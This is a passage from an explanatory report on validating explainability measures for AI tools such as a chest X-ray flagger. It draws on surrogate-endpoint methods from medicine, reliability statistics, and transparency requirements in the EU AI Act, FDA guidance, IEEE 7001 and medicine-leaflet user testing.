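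How often physicians follow wrong AI advice depends on which of their decisions the researcher counts, even on the same cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees categorized the image correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still changed the patient's care plan to follow the AI. A researcher who looked only at the categories would count these as caught errors, although the patient would have received the wrong care.

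### When the rate is informative

An error-detection rate alone is not an explainability score. If physicians reject 70% of one X-ray tool's wrong flags and 50% of another's, the first vendor may have tested more senior physicians or chosen easier errors. A comparison within a single experiment can be much more informative.

The researcher should randomly assign physicians to see explanations or not, so that the groups have similar expertise and attitudes. Both groups should see the same wrong flags, with the same answers and confidence levels from the tool. Otherwise, a change in the AI's accuracy can look like an effect of the explanation, as may have happened with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning.

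The researcher also has to count how many correct flags physicians reject. In the mammography experiment, radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with the AI, so encouraging them to disagree more could easily have made them less accurate. Here are invented results for two explanations of the X-ray tool's flags.

| | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected |
|---|---|---|
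| No explanation | 40% | 15% |
| Explanation A | 60% | 15% |
| Explanation B | 60% | 35% |

Both explanations raise the error-detection rate by 20 points, but only explanation A helps physicians tell wrong flags from correct ones. Explanation B makes them more suspicious of all flags, which a hospital could do more easily by telling them that the tool is unreliable.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error-detection rate from 25% to 35%, such an experiment would need about 330 judgments of wrong flags in each group, even if every judgment were independent. Judgments by the same physician tend to resemble each other, so the real requirement is higher. The ChestAId experiment had 191 such judgments in one group and 238 in the other.

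Even a well-run comparison shows only that an explanation helped physicians catch errors, perhaps just by making them look harder at the image. A third group that sees a traffic light or a shuffled explanation would help show whether the content made the difference. The researcher could also include some wrong flags caused by the hospital's label and others caused by a misleading shadow on the lung. If physicians with an accurate heatmap reject more of the flags caused by the label, but no more of the others, they have probably learned something about how the tool works. If they reject more of both, the heatmap may only have made them more careful.

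## How to test whether a score tracks comprehension

A computed score or a short questionnaire could replace most comprehension tests with physicians if it rises and falls with how much physicians understand. Psychologists and medical statisticians have standard methods for checking such substitutes, and a few researchers have begun to apply these methods to explainability scores.

### Reliability and validity

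Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a physician predicts 16 of the X-ray tool's 20 outputs correctly on Monday and 9 of 20 on an equivalent test on Tuesday. If most physicians' results vary this much, the test is unreliable because luck affects them too much.

Validity is how far a measurement supports the conclusions people draw from it. A program that counts the red pixels in a heatmap gives the same answer every time, so the count is reliable, but it would be a poor measure of what a physician understood from the heatmap.

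Content validity is whether a measure covers what it is supposed to measure. Sovrano and Vitali's heart quiz had poor content validity as a test of explainability because most of its questions were about heart disease and hardly any were about the predictor. To write better questions, researchers need to define clearly what the explanation should teach. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers rarely do this.

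For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to adjust the reading, and common attribution methods then attribute part of the prediction to age. A physician could correctly learn that the model uses age but wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease. A test with good content validity would include a question that would reveal this mistake.

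A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. If physicians who predict the X-ray tool's outputs well are also good at identifying which changes would flip those outputs, both tests probably measure knowledge of the tool.

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement among 20 measures of 15 question-answering systems, which explained each answer by listing supporting sentences from Wikipedia. Five people rated each system. Scores that compared a system's answers with the correct ones fell in the same statistical group as people's ratings of correctness. But the public leaderboard ranked systems by a score that covered both answers and explanations, and that score was grouped only with other automated scores. The grouping is tentative because the study included only 15 systems.

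A measure has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of other things. The questionnaire in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) covers six qualities of explanations. The answers for each quality were consistent (alpha between 0.71 and 0.88), but the six sets of answers were too strongly related to count as separate measurements. People may mostly have been reporting one general impression. A simulation test for the X-ray tool would have poor discriminant validity if it ranked physicians in the same order as an ordinary radiology exam.

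A measure has criterion validity if it predicts the outcome people care about, called the criterion. The criterion for a computed score could be the result of a comprehension test, and the criterion for that test could be how well physicians tell the tool's right and wrong flags apart at work. A score can predict one criterion but not another, so a claim to have validated a score is incomplete without the criterion.

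### How unreliable measures hide a relationship

Random errors weaken correlations. If two measures have independent errors, then on average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in results that is not due to luck, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the true correlation between a computed score and comprehension is 0.60, the score has a reliability of 0.90 and the comprehension test has a reliability of 0.50. The researcher should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.40. Even a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.67.

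The experiment by Baer and colleagues with wavy lines shows why this matters. They divided participants into four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped the correct stretch of the line by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They don't report the reliability of their 20-question test, but a standard formula, Kuder-Richardson 21, gives an estimate from the published averages:

reliability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M × (k − M) / (k × s²))

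Here k is the number of questions, M is the average number of correct answers and s is their standard deviation. The last column of the table assumes that the other measure is perfectly reliable.

| Heatmap overlap | Average correct | Standard deviation | Estimated reliability | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 0.67 | 0.82 |
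| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The same test was reliable in one group and almost useless in another, which saw poor heatmaps. Nearly everyone in that group was guessing, so the differences between their results were mostly due to luck.

In the experiment, people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their test results at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully accurate, but mostly close to zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most. In the 70% and 55% groups, the low correlations could also come from the test, because there was little real difference in performance. That explanation doesn't work well for the 85% group, where the test was still fairly reliable.

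A researcher can raise reliability by asking more questions or averaging over more people. Both are worth doing before concluding that a score has failed.

### Seven computed scores against people's ratings

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested seven computed scores for counterfactuals. They used models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person had, and whether a patient had heart disease. A program generated counterfactuals for these models, and the researchers chose 85 with a wide range of scores.

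The 167 participants, recruited online, each rated 12 counterfactuals. They used a four-point scale to rate whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into a combined rating. About 24 people rated each counterfactual.

Only the trust score, one of the seven scores, correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The trust score measures whether the altered case is closer to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. Despite its name, it doesn't measure people's trust. The other six correlations, including those for sparsity and proximity, were smaller than 0.1.

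The results for the separate datasets were less uniform.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Several negative ones, from −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Several positive ones, from 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant, in mixed directions |

For example, one score measures how unrelated the changed inputs are to each other. Higher scores went with lower rating numbers for mushrooms but higher ones for obesity. A developer who had tested this score only on mushrooms would have interpreted it backwards for obesity. Some of the overall correlations may therefore be near zero because opposite relationships canceled out.

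We can be more confident that the correlations changed direction between datasets than about which dataset had which direction. Answers ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No". Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing this scale before calculating the correlations, yet they conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, which follows only if a high number means a good rating. If they did not reverse the scale, people preferred more changes, and counterfactuals with better trust scores got worse ratings.

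The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from combinations of scores. They tested all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, checking the predictions on counterfactuals that the model had not been fitted to. Wherever they report the average performance of a kind of model, it was worse than guessing the mean rating every time. In one of the better results, a combination of three scores accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. But that was the best of 127 combinations tried on 25 counterfactuals, so luck probably contributed.

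This is good evidence against using any of the seven scores as a general substitute for people's ratings. It is weaker evidence that the scores are uninformative, because a study with 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. With 25 counterfactuals, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.40.

Unreliable ratings may also have lowered the correlations. The five answers were consistent with each other (alpha 0.88), but participants agreed little about which counterfactuals were better, and the averages were only modestly reliable. If one person's rating had a reliability of 0.05, the average of 24 people's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.56, and even a perfect score would be expected to reach a correlation of only 0.75. A strong relationship would therefore look weaker but still be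 visible.

The study also has little bearing on comprehension, because no one had to predict what a model would do or answer a question with a right answer. Comparing a computed score with these ratings therefore would not establish whether the score tracks what people learn.

### One design, several outcomes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on apartment pricing that measured what people could do, including whether they corrected the model's large mistake on an apartment with three bathrooms. The result for that mistake depended on the experimental procedure.

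| Participants | What was different | Did people correct the mistake less when they saw the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 800 | Half got a warning about unusual layouts | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

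A transparency score might give points for a visible formula and for having few inputs. People were best at predicting the model with the design that would score highest, but a visible formula made them worse at correcting the model's large mistake, so a score meant to track that ability should deduct points for it.

Adding up points would have been misleading even about how well people could predict the model's output. People who saw the eight-input formula predicted it less well than every other group, including those who had the same model with its formula hidden. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, but it appeared in both experiments.

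People may fail to correct the price even if they understand the model. Someone could know how much the formula adds for each bathroom and not notice that this apartment has three. The effect of the warning supports this interpretation. Error correction therefore depends on attention as well as comprehension. A researcher who wants to know which one an explanation has changed needs to test both.

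The experiments also show how one measurement can interfere with another. In the first two, people guessed what the model would predict and then gave their own price with that guess still on the screen. Those who could predict the model well had guessed a high price, which may have pulled their own price up. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained when the fourth experiment left out the guess. Still, the possible interference is a good reason not to put a simulation test in the middle of a decision task.

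### Predicting the AI and making the decision

In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on judging the fat content of meals, people caught more of the AI's errors when its explanations showed photographs of similar meals than when they listed ingredients. This difference did not appear when people only had to predict the AI's output. People's opinions of the two explanations also reversed between the tasks.

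| | When predicting the AI | When making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI more with | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred the AI with | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |

A designer using ratings from the prediction task would have chosen explanations based on similar meals, while one using ratings from the decision task would have chosen explanations based on ingredients. The ingredient explanations would have been worse for catching the AI's errors, even though the ratings favoring them came from people doing the real task. Over all the meals, including those the AI got right, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

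Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. Eleven people are too few to settle this, but researchers should be careful about asking participants to think aloud in a test meant to resemble ordinary work.

The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. However, they compared only two kinds of explanation, on one task. This is enough to show that a prediction task can mislead, but to learn how often it does, researchers would need to test many pairs of explanations both ways.

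### What medicine requires of a substitute

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumor size, because waiting to count strokes or deaths would take years. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 20% and 78% of trials rely on one for their main result, depending on the disease and the definition.

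Weir and Taylor (2022) note in *Informed decision‐making* that some drugs approved on the basis of a surrogate later turned out to increase deaths. They describe three ways this can happen. The surrogate may be associated with the disease without causing it, it may lie on only one of several routes from the disease to the outcome, or the drug may have harmful effects elsewhere in the body.

All three have counterparts in explainability. A faithfulness score might be high mainly for simple images, which people understand anyway. It might measure a heatmap's accuracy when the color scale confuses most physicians. A change that raises the score might also make the heatmap harder to read.

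#### Why a correlation is not enough

In an invented example, two heatmap methods, A and B, each explain the same four X-rays. Different physicians then predict how the tool will respond to altered versions of those X-rays.

| X-ray | Score, A | Correct predictions, A | Score, B | Correct predictions, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.3 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 65% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.7 | 70% |
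| 4 | 0.7 | 85% | 0.9 | 80% |
| Average | 0.4 | 70% | 0.6 | 65% |

Within each method, the correlation between the score and comprehension is 1. Across all eight heatmaps it is 0.80, which most researchers would consider high. Yet on every X-ray, method B's heatmap has a higher score than method A's, and physicians understand it less. A developer who switched from A to B to improve the score would make the tool harder to understand.

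The correlation comes from differences between the X-rays. X-ray 4 might show one obvious patch of haze, which is easy for a heatmap to mark and for a physician to follow, while X-ray 1 is complicated. The score tracks how easy the image is, which doesn't help anyone choose a method. Medical researchers see the same pattern when healthier patients have better test results and also live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* quotes Fleming and DeMets's warning that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and adds that candidate surrogates usually work for comparing patients but more rarely for comparing treatments.

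In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed formal criteria for a valid surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, turns them into four conditions. With "explanation" in place of "treatment" and "comprehension" in place of the patient's outcome, they are:

1. Changing the explanation improves comprehension.
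2. Changing the explanation improves the score.
3. The score and comprehension are correlated.
4. Among cases with the same score, the change of explanation no longer makes a difference to comprehension.

Switching from A to B meets the second and third conditions but fails the first, because comprehension falls. It also fails the fourth, because the difference in physicians' accuracy between the methods grows from 5 percentage points to 15 when we compare heatmaps with equal scores. Where both methods score 0.5, physicians get 75% right with A and 60% with B.

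*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes these conditions as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* discusses one reason, which is that a surrogate can satisfy them without any causal link to the outcome when something else influences both.

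#### Changing the score and measuring the result

The more direct approach is to run many randomized trials and check whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. In the hierarchy of evidence that Weir and Taylor describe, this ranks highest, a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome comes next, and biological plausibility alone is at the bottom. Most computed explainability scores would be at the bottom, because the usual argument for them is that a faithful explanation should be easier to learn from.

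Baer and colleagues' experiment is a rare attempt at a better test. They changed only the position of the heatmap and kept its appearance the same, so any difference in comprehension came from the change in overlap. They also decided in advance that a 10-percentage-point loss in accuracy (two more mistakes in 20 questions) would matter.

| Change in overlap | Change in correct predictions, in points | 95% confidence interval |
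|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 |
| From 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 |
| From 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 |

More accurate heatmaps helped people, so the score has some validity as a substitute for measuring comprehension. But a 15-point increase in the score raised comprehension by about 8 points in one part of the scale and by little or nothing between 55% and 70%. A developer who improved a heatmap from 55% to 70% could therefore report progress without helping anyone. People in the 70% group were already close to guessing, so the 55% group had little room to do worse. The comparison between 85% and 100%, which matters most for good heatmaps, was inconclusive.

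We also can't apply the results directly to the scores that developers normally use. Researchers can measure overlap with a known correct region only when they have designed the task themselves. For a real model, they would have to use something like a deletion score. The study had no group without heatmaps either, so we can't tell whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none.

In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as better prepared by the practice round tended to make smaller errors on the test (r = −0.39). Errors differed significantly between the groups given useful explanations, placebo explanations and no explanations, but the ratings did not. The ratings were therefore a better guide to who had done well than to which explanation had helped. A larger study might have found a difference in ratings between the groups, but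 the correlation among individuals is not a reason to expect one.

Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, considers a surrogate highly valid only if the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with the outcome it stands in for has a lower end of at least 0.85. If researchers applied this standard to explainability by comparing the average score and average comprehension of ten explanation methods, they would need an observed correlation of about 0.96. Recruiting more people for each method would make the averages more accurate but would not replace testing more methods.

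Even a strong correlation of this kind doesn't prove that a score is a valid surrogate for comprehension. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, a simulation of cancer screening trials, finds that an invalid surrogate can still correlate significantly with deaths across trials. In explainability, teams that work hard on faithfulness may also design clearer displays. Comprehension would then rise along with the faithfulness score, even if the clearer displays caused the entire improvement.

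Medicine often falls short of its own standards. Weir and Taylor cite a review of US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates, which found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of the approvals. Explainability researchers have less excuse for not comparing their scores with comprehension, because a comprehension test takes minutes, while a survival study takes years.

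### A validation protocol

The following procedure would test whether a computed score or a questionnaire is a good substitute for a comprehension test. It uses the X-ray tool as an example.

1. Write down the claim, including the users and the purpose. "The deletion score measures explainability" is too vague to test. "When a heatmap's deletion score improves, emergency physicians get better at predicting the tool's flags" can turn out to be false. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for publishing such details, with fields for the property a score is supposed to measure, the setting in which researchers tested it and the evidence that it works.

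2. Recruit the users named in the claim and give them a realistic task. Lay people can help find confusing questions in a pilot study, which is also the time to check that the test is reliable. Their results should not stand in for the physicians' results.

3. Prepare several explanations with different scores. Some should be versions of the same heatmap that differ in as little else as possible, like the shifted heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Others should come from different methods, because those are the choices that developers actually face. The tool's flags must be the same for everyone.

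4. Assign physicians to the explanations at random, and include two comparison groups. One group sees no explanation, and the other sees a placebo, such as a heatmap made for a different patient's X-ray. The researcher should calculate the score for the placebo as well. If it scores as well as a real heatmap but teaches physicians less, the score has failed.

5. Include unusual cases and report them separately. For the X-ray tool, these could be images with another hospital's label, as well as images that the tool gets wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their unusual apartments at the end, because people may trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, which would affect their later answers.

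6. Measure decisions as well as comprehension, preferably in different physicians. One set predicts the tool's outputs, and the other diagnoses patients with its help. Manyara and colleagues similarly encourage trials that use a surrogate to collect the outcome that matters too, partly so that later researchers can check the surrogate.

7. Calculate the sample size, and decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group to detect a difference of 8.6 points. Their participants' results varied more than expected, so the comparison between 100% and 85% could reliably detect only about 10 points. With that much variation, a two-sided test needs about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference and about 280 for a 5-point difference.

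8. Repeat the test on new systems. Liedeker and colleagues' results changed direction between mushrooms and obesity, so success with one X-ray tool is weak evidence about a tool for skin lesions. Before each new experiment, the researcher should use the score to predict which of two explanations people will understand better. If the prediction is right in 14 of 15 comparisons, a developer could reasonably use the score to choose between similar explanations without testing each one on people. Nine out of 15 would be no better than what a coin toss often achieves.

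## How transparency principles become numerical requirements

A validated comprehension test can measure how much physicians understand about an AI tool, but it can't determine how much they should understand. Laws and standards usually start from a principle, such as "users should be able to understand the system's output". To turn that principle into a requirement that a tool can pass or fail, someone has to decide which users and outputs it covers, what counts as understanding, how to test it, and what result is good enough.

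### From a principle to a pass mark

Suppose a regulator applies the principle to the X-ray tool by requiring physicians to predict at least 80% of its outputs correctly. Some of the images carry a label from another hospital, which can mislead the tool. Here are invented results for two groups of physicians.

| | Ordinary images | Images with another hospital's label | Daily mix (95% ordinary) | Half of each |
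|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 92% | 70% | 90.9% | 81.0% |
| Emergency physicians | 84% | 45% | 82.1% | 64.5% |

The tool passes with both groups if the test images reflect daily work. If half the images carry the other hospital's label, it passes with radiologists and fails with emergency physicians.

Emergency physicians often have to act on an X-ray at night before a radiologist has seen it. Testing only radiologists therefore gives no weight to emergency physicians' misunderstandings, even if the tool's maker sells mainly to radiology departments. The choice of images also affects the weighting. Every output counts equally in the daily mix, while the even split gives extra weight to a small number of patients for whom the tool is most dangerous. Statistics can't determine how much extra weight those patients should get.

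The regulator also defined understanding as the ability to predict the system's decisions, which suits some purposes better than others. A loan applicant can pass a simulation test by correctly predicting that the bank will refuse them again, without learning anything they could use in an appeal. The applicant needs to know the reasons for the refusal, while a hospital may care most about whether physicians catch errors.

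The test could require a certain level of comprehension or a certain gain from the explanation. If physicians can already predict a simple tool's output 90% of the time without an explanation, the tool easily meets an 80% requirement. But it can't meet a requirement that explanations add 15 percentage points, so that rule would exclude a tool people understand well. Measuring the gain is useful for comparing explanations, but a safety regulator would probably prefer to require a level of comprehension.

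The pass mark could apply to the group's average or to each physician. An average of 82% might mean that everyone scores 82%, or that half score 96% and half 68%. Raising the mark to 90% would keep out more tools that physicians misread, including some that would have caught pneumonia the physicians missed. Evidence can help estimate the harm from misread tools and the harm from missed pneumonia, but the regulator still has to decide how to weigh them.

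### What existing rules ask for

#### The EU's AI Act

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", with instructions that are "comprehensible to deployers". A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, usually the hospital in the case of an X-ray tool. Comprehension has to be tested on individual people, but the article doesn't specify which hospital staff must understand the tool. It also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" without providing a way to measure it. It does require the instructions to state how accurate the system is and which metrics the developer used.

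In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Article 13. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need independent safety checks under EU law, including most diagnostic software. A tool already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

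The European Commission's text of *Article 86* lets people affected by a decision involving AI ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on a system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A person refused a bank loan could qualify, but a patient whose pneumonia the X-ray tool missed probably could not, because Annex III does not list ordinary diagnostic tools.

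The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Some people can already get an explanation under EU data protection law. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, discusses the case of a woman whom an algorithm had judged too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the company had to explain the procedure and principles behind her result in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that a kind of counterfactual might be, in which the company explains how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

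Technical standards could still bring a measured level of comprehension into EU law, because the AI Act presumes that systems following official standards comply with the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.

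#### The FDA's condition for clinical software

American law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance (January 29, 2026) recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends showing clinicians the relevant facts about the patient and any missing inputs, with the information that matters most for the decision first to avoid overloading them.

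The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet this condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. This approach sensibly accounts for context, since a description that is useful in a clinic might not help in a resuscitation room.

But the condition is about what the software is intended to do, and a developer can intend clinicians to understand a recommendation without checking that they do. The guidance says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it gives no number of participants or pass mark. The X-ray tool couldn't use the exemption anyway, because software that analyzes medical images remains a device.

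#### Graded levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an engineering association, comes closer to a numerical scale. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A system can therefore have a high level for investigators and a low one for users. These are the levels for users, in simplified form.

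| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | A manual with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the system's latest action, on request |
| 4 | An answer about what the system would do in a given situation, on request |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs |

These levels describe features of the system, so assessors can check them fairly objectively. But the levels don't measure how much users learn. Physicians might learn more from a good manual at level 1 than from a confusing heatmap at level 3. As with questionnaire answers, the steps between levels may not be equal, so averaging levels across the five groups would make little sense.

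None of these rules sets a measured level of comprehension.

| Rule | Who should understand | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Deployers | Sufficient transparency and comprehensible instructions |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation |
| FDA condition | Clinicians | A basis for recommendations that they can review |
| IEEE 7001 | Five separate groups | Specific documents and features at each level |

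### What a count of disclosures measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a score out of 100 to companies that build large general-purpose AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses where its training data came from or how much computing power it used, and award a point for each one the company satisfies.

In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies withdrew published information.

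These scores measure how much information is available, which is useful to know because outside researchers can't investigate a model's training data if the company won't describe it. Yes-or-no indicators are also relatively easy to check.

The index doesn't measure whether readers understand the disclosures or whether anyone can explain a particular output. A company could gain a point by publishing a technical description that only a few specialists can follow. The total also gives every indicator the same weight, which is another value judgment. A hospital might care far more about a model's known failures than about the electricity used to train it. So IBM's 95 isn't evidence that a hospital's physicians would understand an IBM model better than one from a company that scored 40.

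### The comprehension test for medicine leaflets

EU law already has a comprehension requirement for the leaflets in medicine boxes. A company must consult the kinds of people who would take the medicine and use what it learns to make the leaflet readable and easy to follow. In the presentation *User test*, Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, summarizes what users have to do as "find, understand, act".

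The pass mark comes from the European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) and its earlier *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006), not from the law itself. They describe one acceptable method, and companies can propose others. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. The company decides which messages matter most for using the medicine safely. A British policy, *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers*, gives the medicine's purpose, the dose and significant side effects as examples.
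2. It writes questions about those messages, usually 12 to 15, and tries them out on a few people.
3. Ten people who might plausibly use the medicine answer the questions in individual interviews, with the leaflet in front of them. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* explains that participants should find the information, answer in their own words and act appropriately in an imagined situation.
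4. The company rewrites any passages that caused trouble and tests the new version on other people.
5. Once a round of ten goes well, ten more people test the same version, for a total of 20.

For a painkiller, an interviewer might ask, "You took two tablets at eight o'clock and you're still in pain at ten. What would you do?" Someone who can repeat the instruction to wait four hours but would take two more tablets has not understood it well enough.

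The guideline's pass mark requires 90% of participants to find the information and 90% of those to show that they understand it. Together, that is 81% of participants, and 16 out of 20 is a pass under the 2006 guidance. Each question has to reach the mark separately, so a company can't make up for confusion about the maximum dose with perfect answers about storage, as it could if the requirement were an average. But the mark is the same for both questions, even though a mistake about the dose could be much more harmful.

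#### How much a pass shows

Twenty people are enough to find badly written passages, but too few to measure comprehension precisely. If 16 out of 20 answer a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider population who could do so runs from about 56% to 94%. The table shows the chance that a question would pass, depending on what share of the population could answer it.

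| People who could answer correctly | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

Requiring every question to pass makes the test stricter. If there were 15 questions and 90% of people could answer each one, the leaflet would have only about a 52% chance of passing them all, assuming the results for different questions were independent. In practice the results are not independent, because the same 20 people answer every question. But a company that keeps testing until its leaflet passes has more chances to pass by luck.

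The Norwegian regulator points out that testing only shows which sections of a leaflet need work, and someone still has to rewrite them. In a 2017 review, more than a decade after the testing requirement came in, the European Commission concluded that the language in leaflets was often too complex, particularly for older people and those with poor literacy. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission wanted more rounds of testing and revision, with a focus on content instead of layout. The Commission was also concerned that translators could lose the plain language that user testing had introduced.

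The interview is also artificial. Participants have the leaflet open and someone is waiting for an answer, whereas a patient at home may never unfold it. The test is useful for measuring whether people can use the leaflet when they try, but it doesn't show how many will try.

### What would carry over to AI systems

Leaflet testing would transfer most easily to an AI tool's instructions, because they are also a fixed text for a particular group of readers. The method already works for other kinds of documents. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) used it to test a summary of why the EU's medicines regulator had approved a drug, with 40 people in four rounds of ten.

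The X-ray tool's maker could list what physicians need to know to use it safely. The list might include that the tool can react to a hospital's label, that nobody has validated it on children, and that a probability of 0.55 is only just enough for a flag. Twenty emergency physicians could then answer questions about these points, such as "The tool has flagged an X-ray from another hospital, and you see nothing wrong in the lungs. What would you do?" This would be a reasonable way to check whether instructions are "comprehensible to deployers", once a regulator had decided that the relevant readers were emergency physicians.

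#### Outputs that differ from case to case

Every patient who takes a certain medicine gets the same leaflet, so 15 questions can cover most of its important messages. The X-ray tool produces a new heatmap for every image, and people may understand one heatmap easily but misread the next. Researchers therefore have to test a sample of heatmaps as well as a sample of people.

Suppose researchers test 60 randomly chosen heatmaps and find that physicians understand all of them. They can conclude with 95% confidence only that physicians would misunderstand fewer than about 5% of the tool's heatmaps. If the tool reads 100,000 X-rays a year, physicians could still misunderstand almost 5,000 heatmaps. The sample also has a 94% chance of not including a type of image that occurs once in 1,000 cases. To test the rare cases that matter most, researchers have to look for them deliberately.

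A leaflet is also supposed to be correct, so acting on it is normally the right answer. The tool is sometimes wrong, so a similar test of its outputs would have to include flags that physicians should reject. Otherwise, a physician who accepted every flag could get a perfect score.

#### Versions that change

Companies don't always have to run a new test for each leaflet. Regulators allow "bridging", in which a company relies on the results for a similar leaflet that has already passed. An assessor can compare the two texts to see how they differ.

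Bridging is riskier for AI because an update can change the tool's behavior without changing its interface. The heatmaps may look as clear as before but mark different things, and physicians who learned to predict the old version may make confident but wrong predictions about the new one.

A developer could check for this by running both versions on the same few thousand X-rays. If the flags and heatmaps were nearly identical, including on unusual images, the developer could reasonably rely on the earlier test. If they differed, the developer could test physicians on a sample of the cases that changed. Someone would have to decide how much change is acceptable, but the AI Act already makes a similar distinction when it exempts older systems until their designs change significantly.

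### Whether a single threshold makes sense

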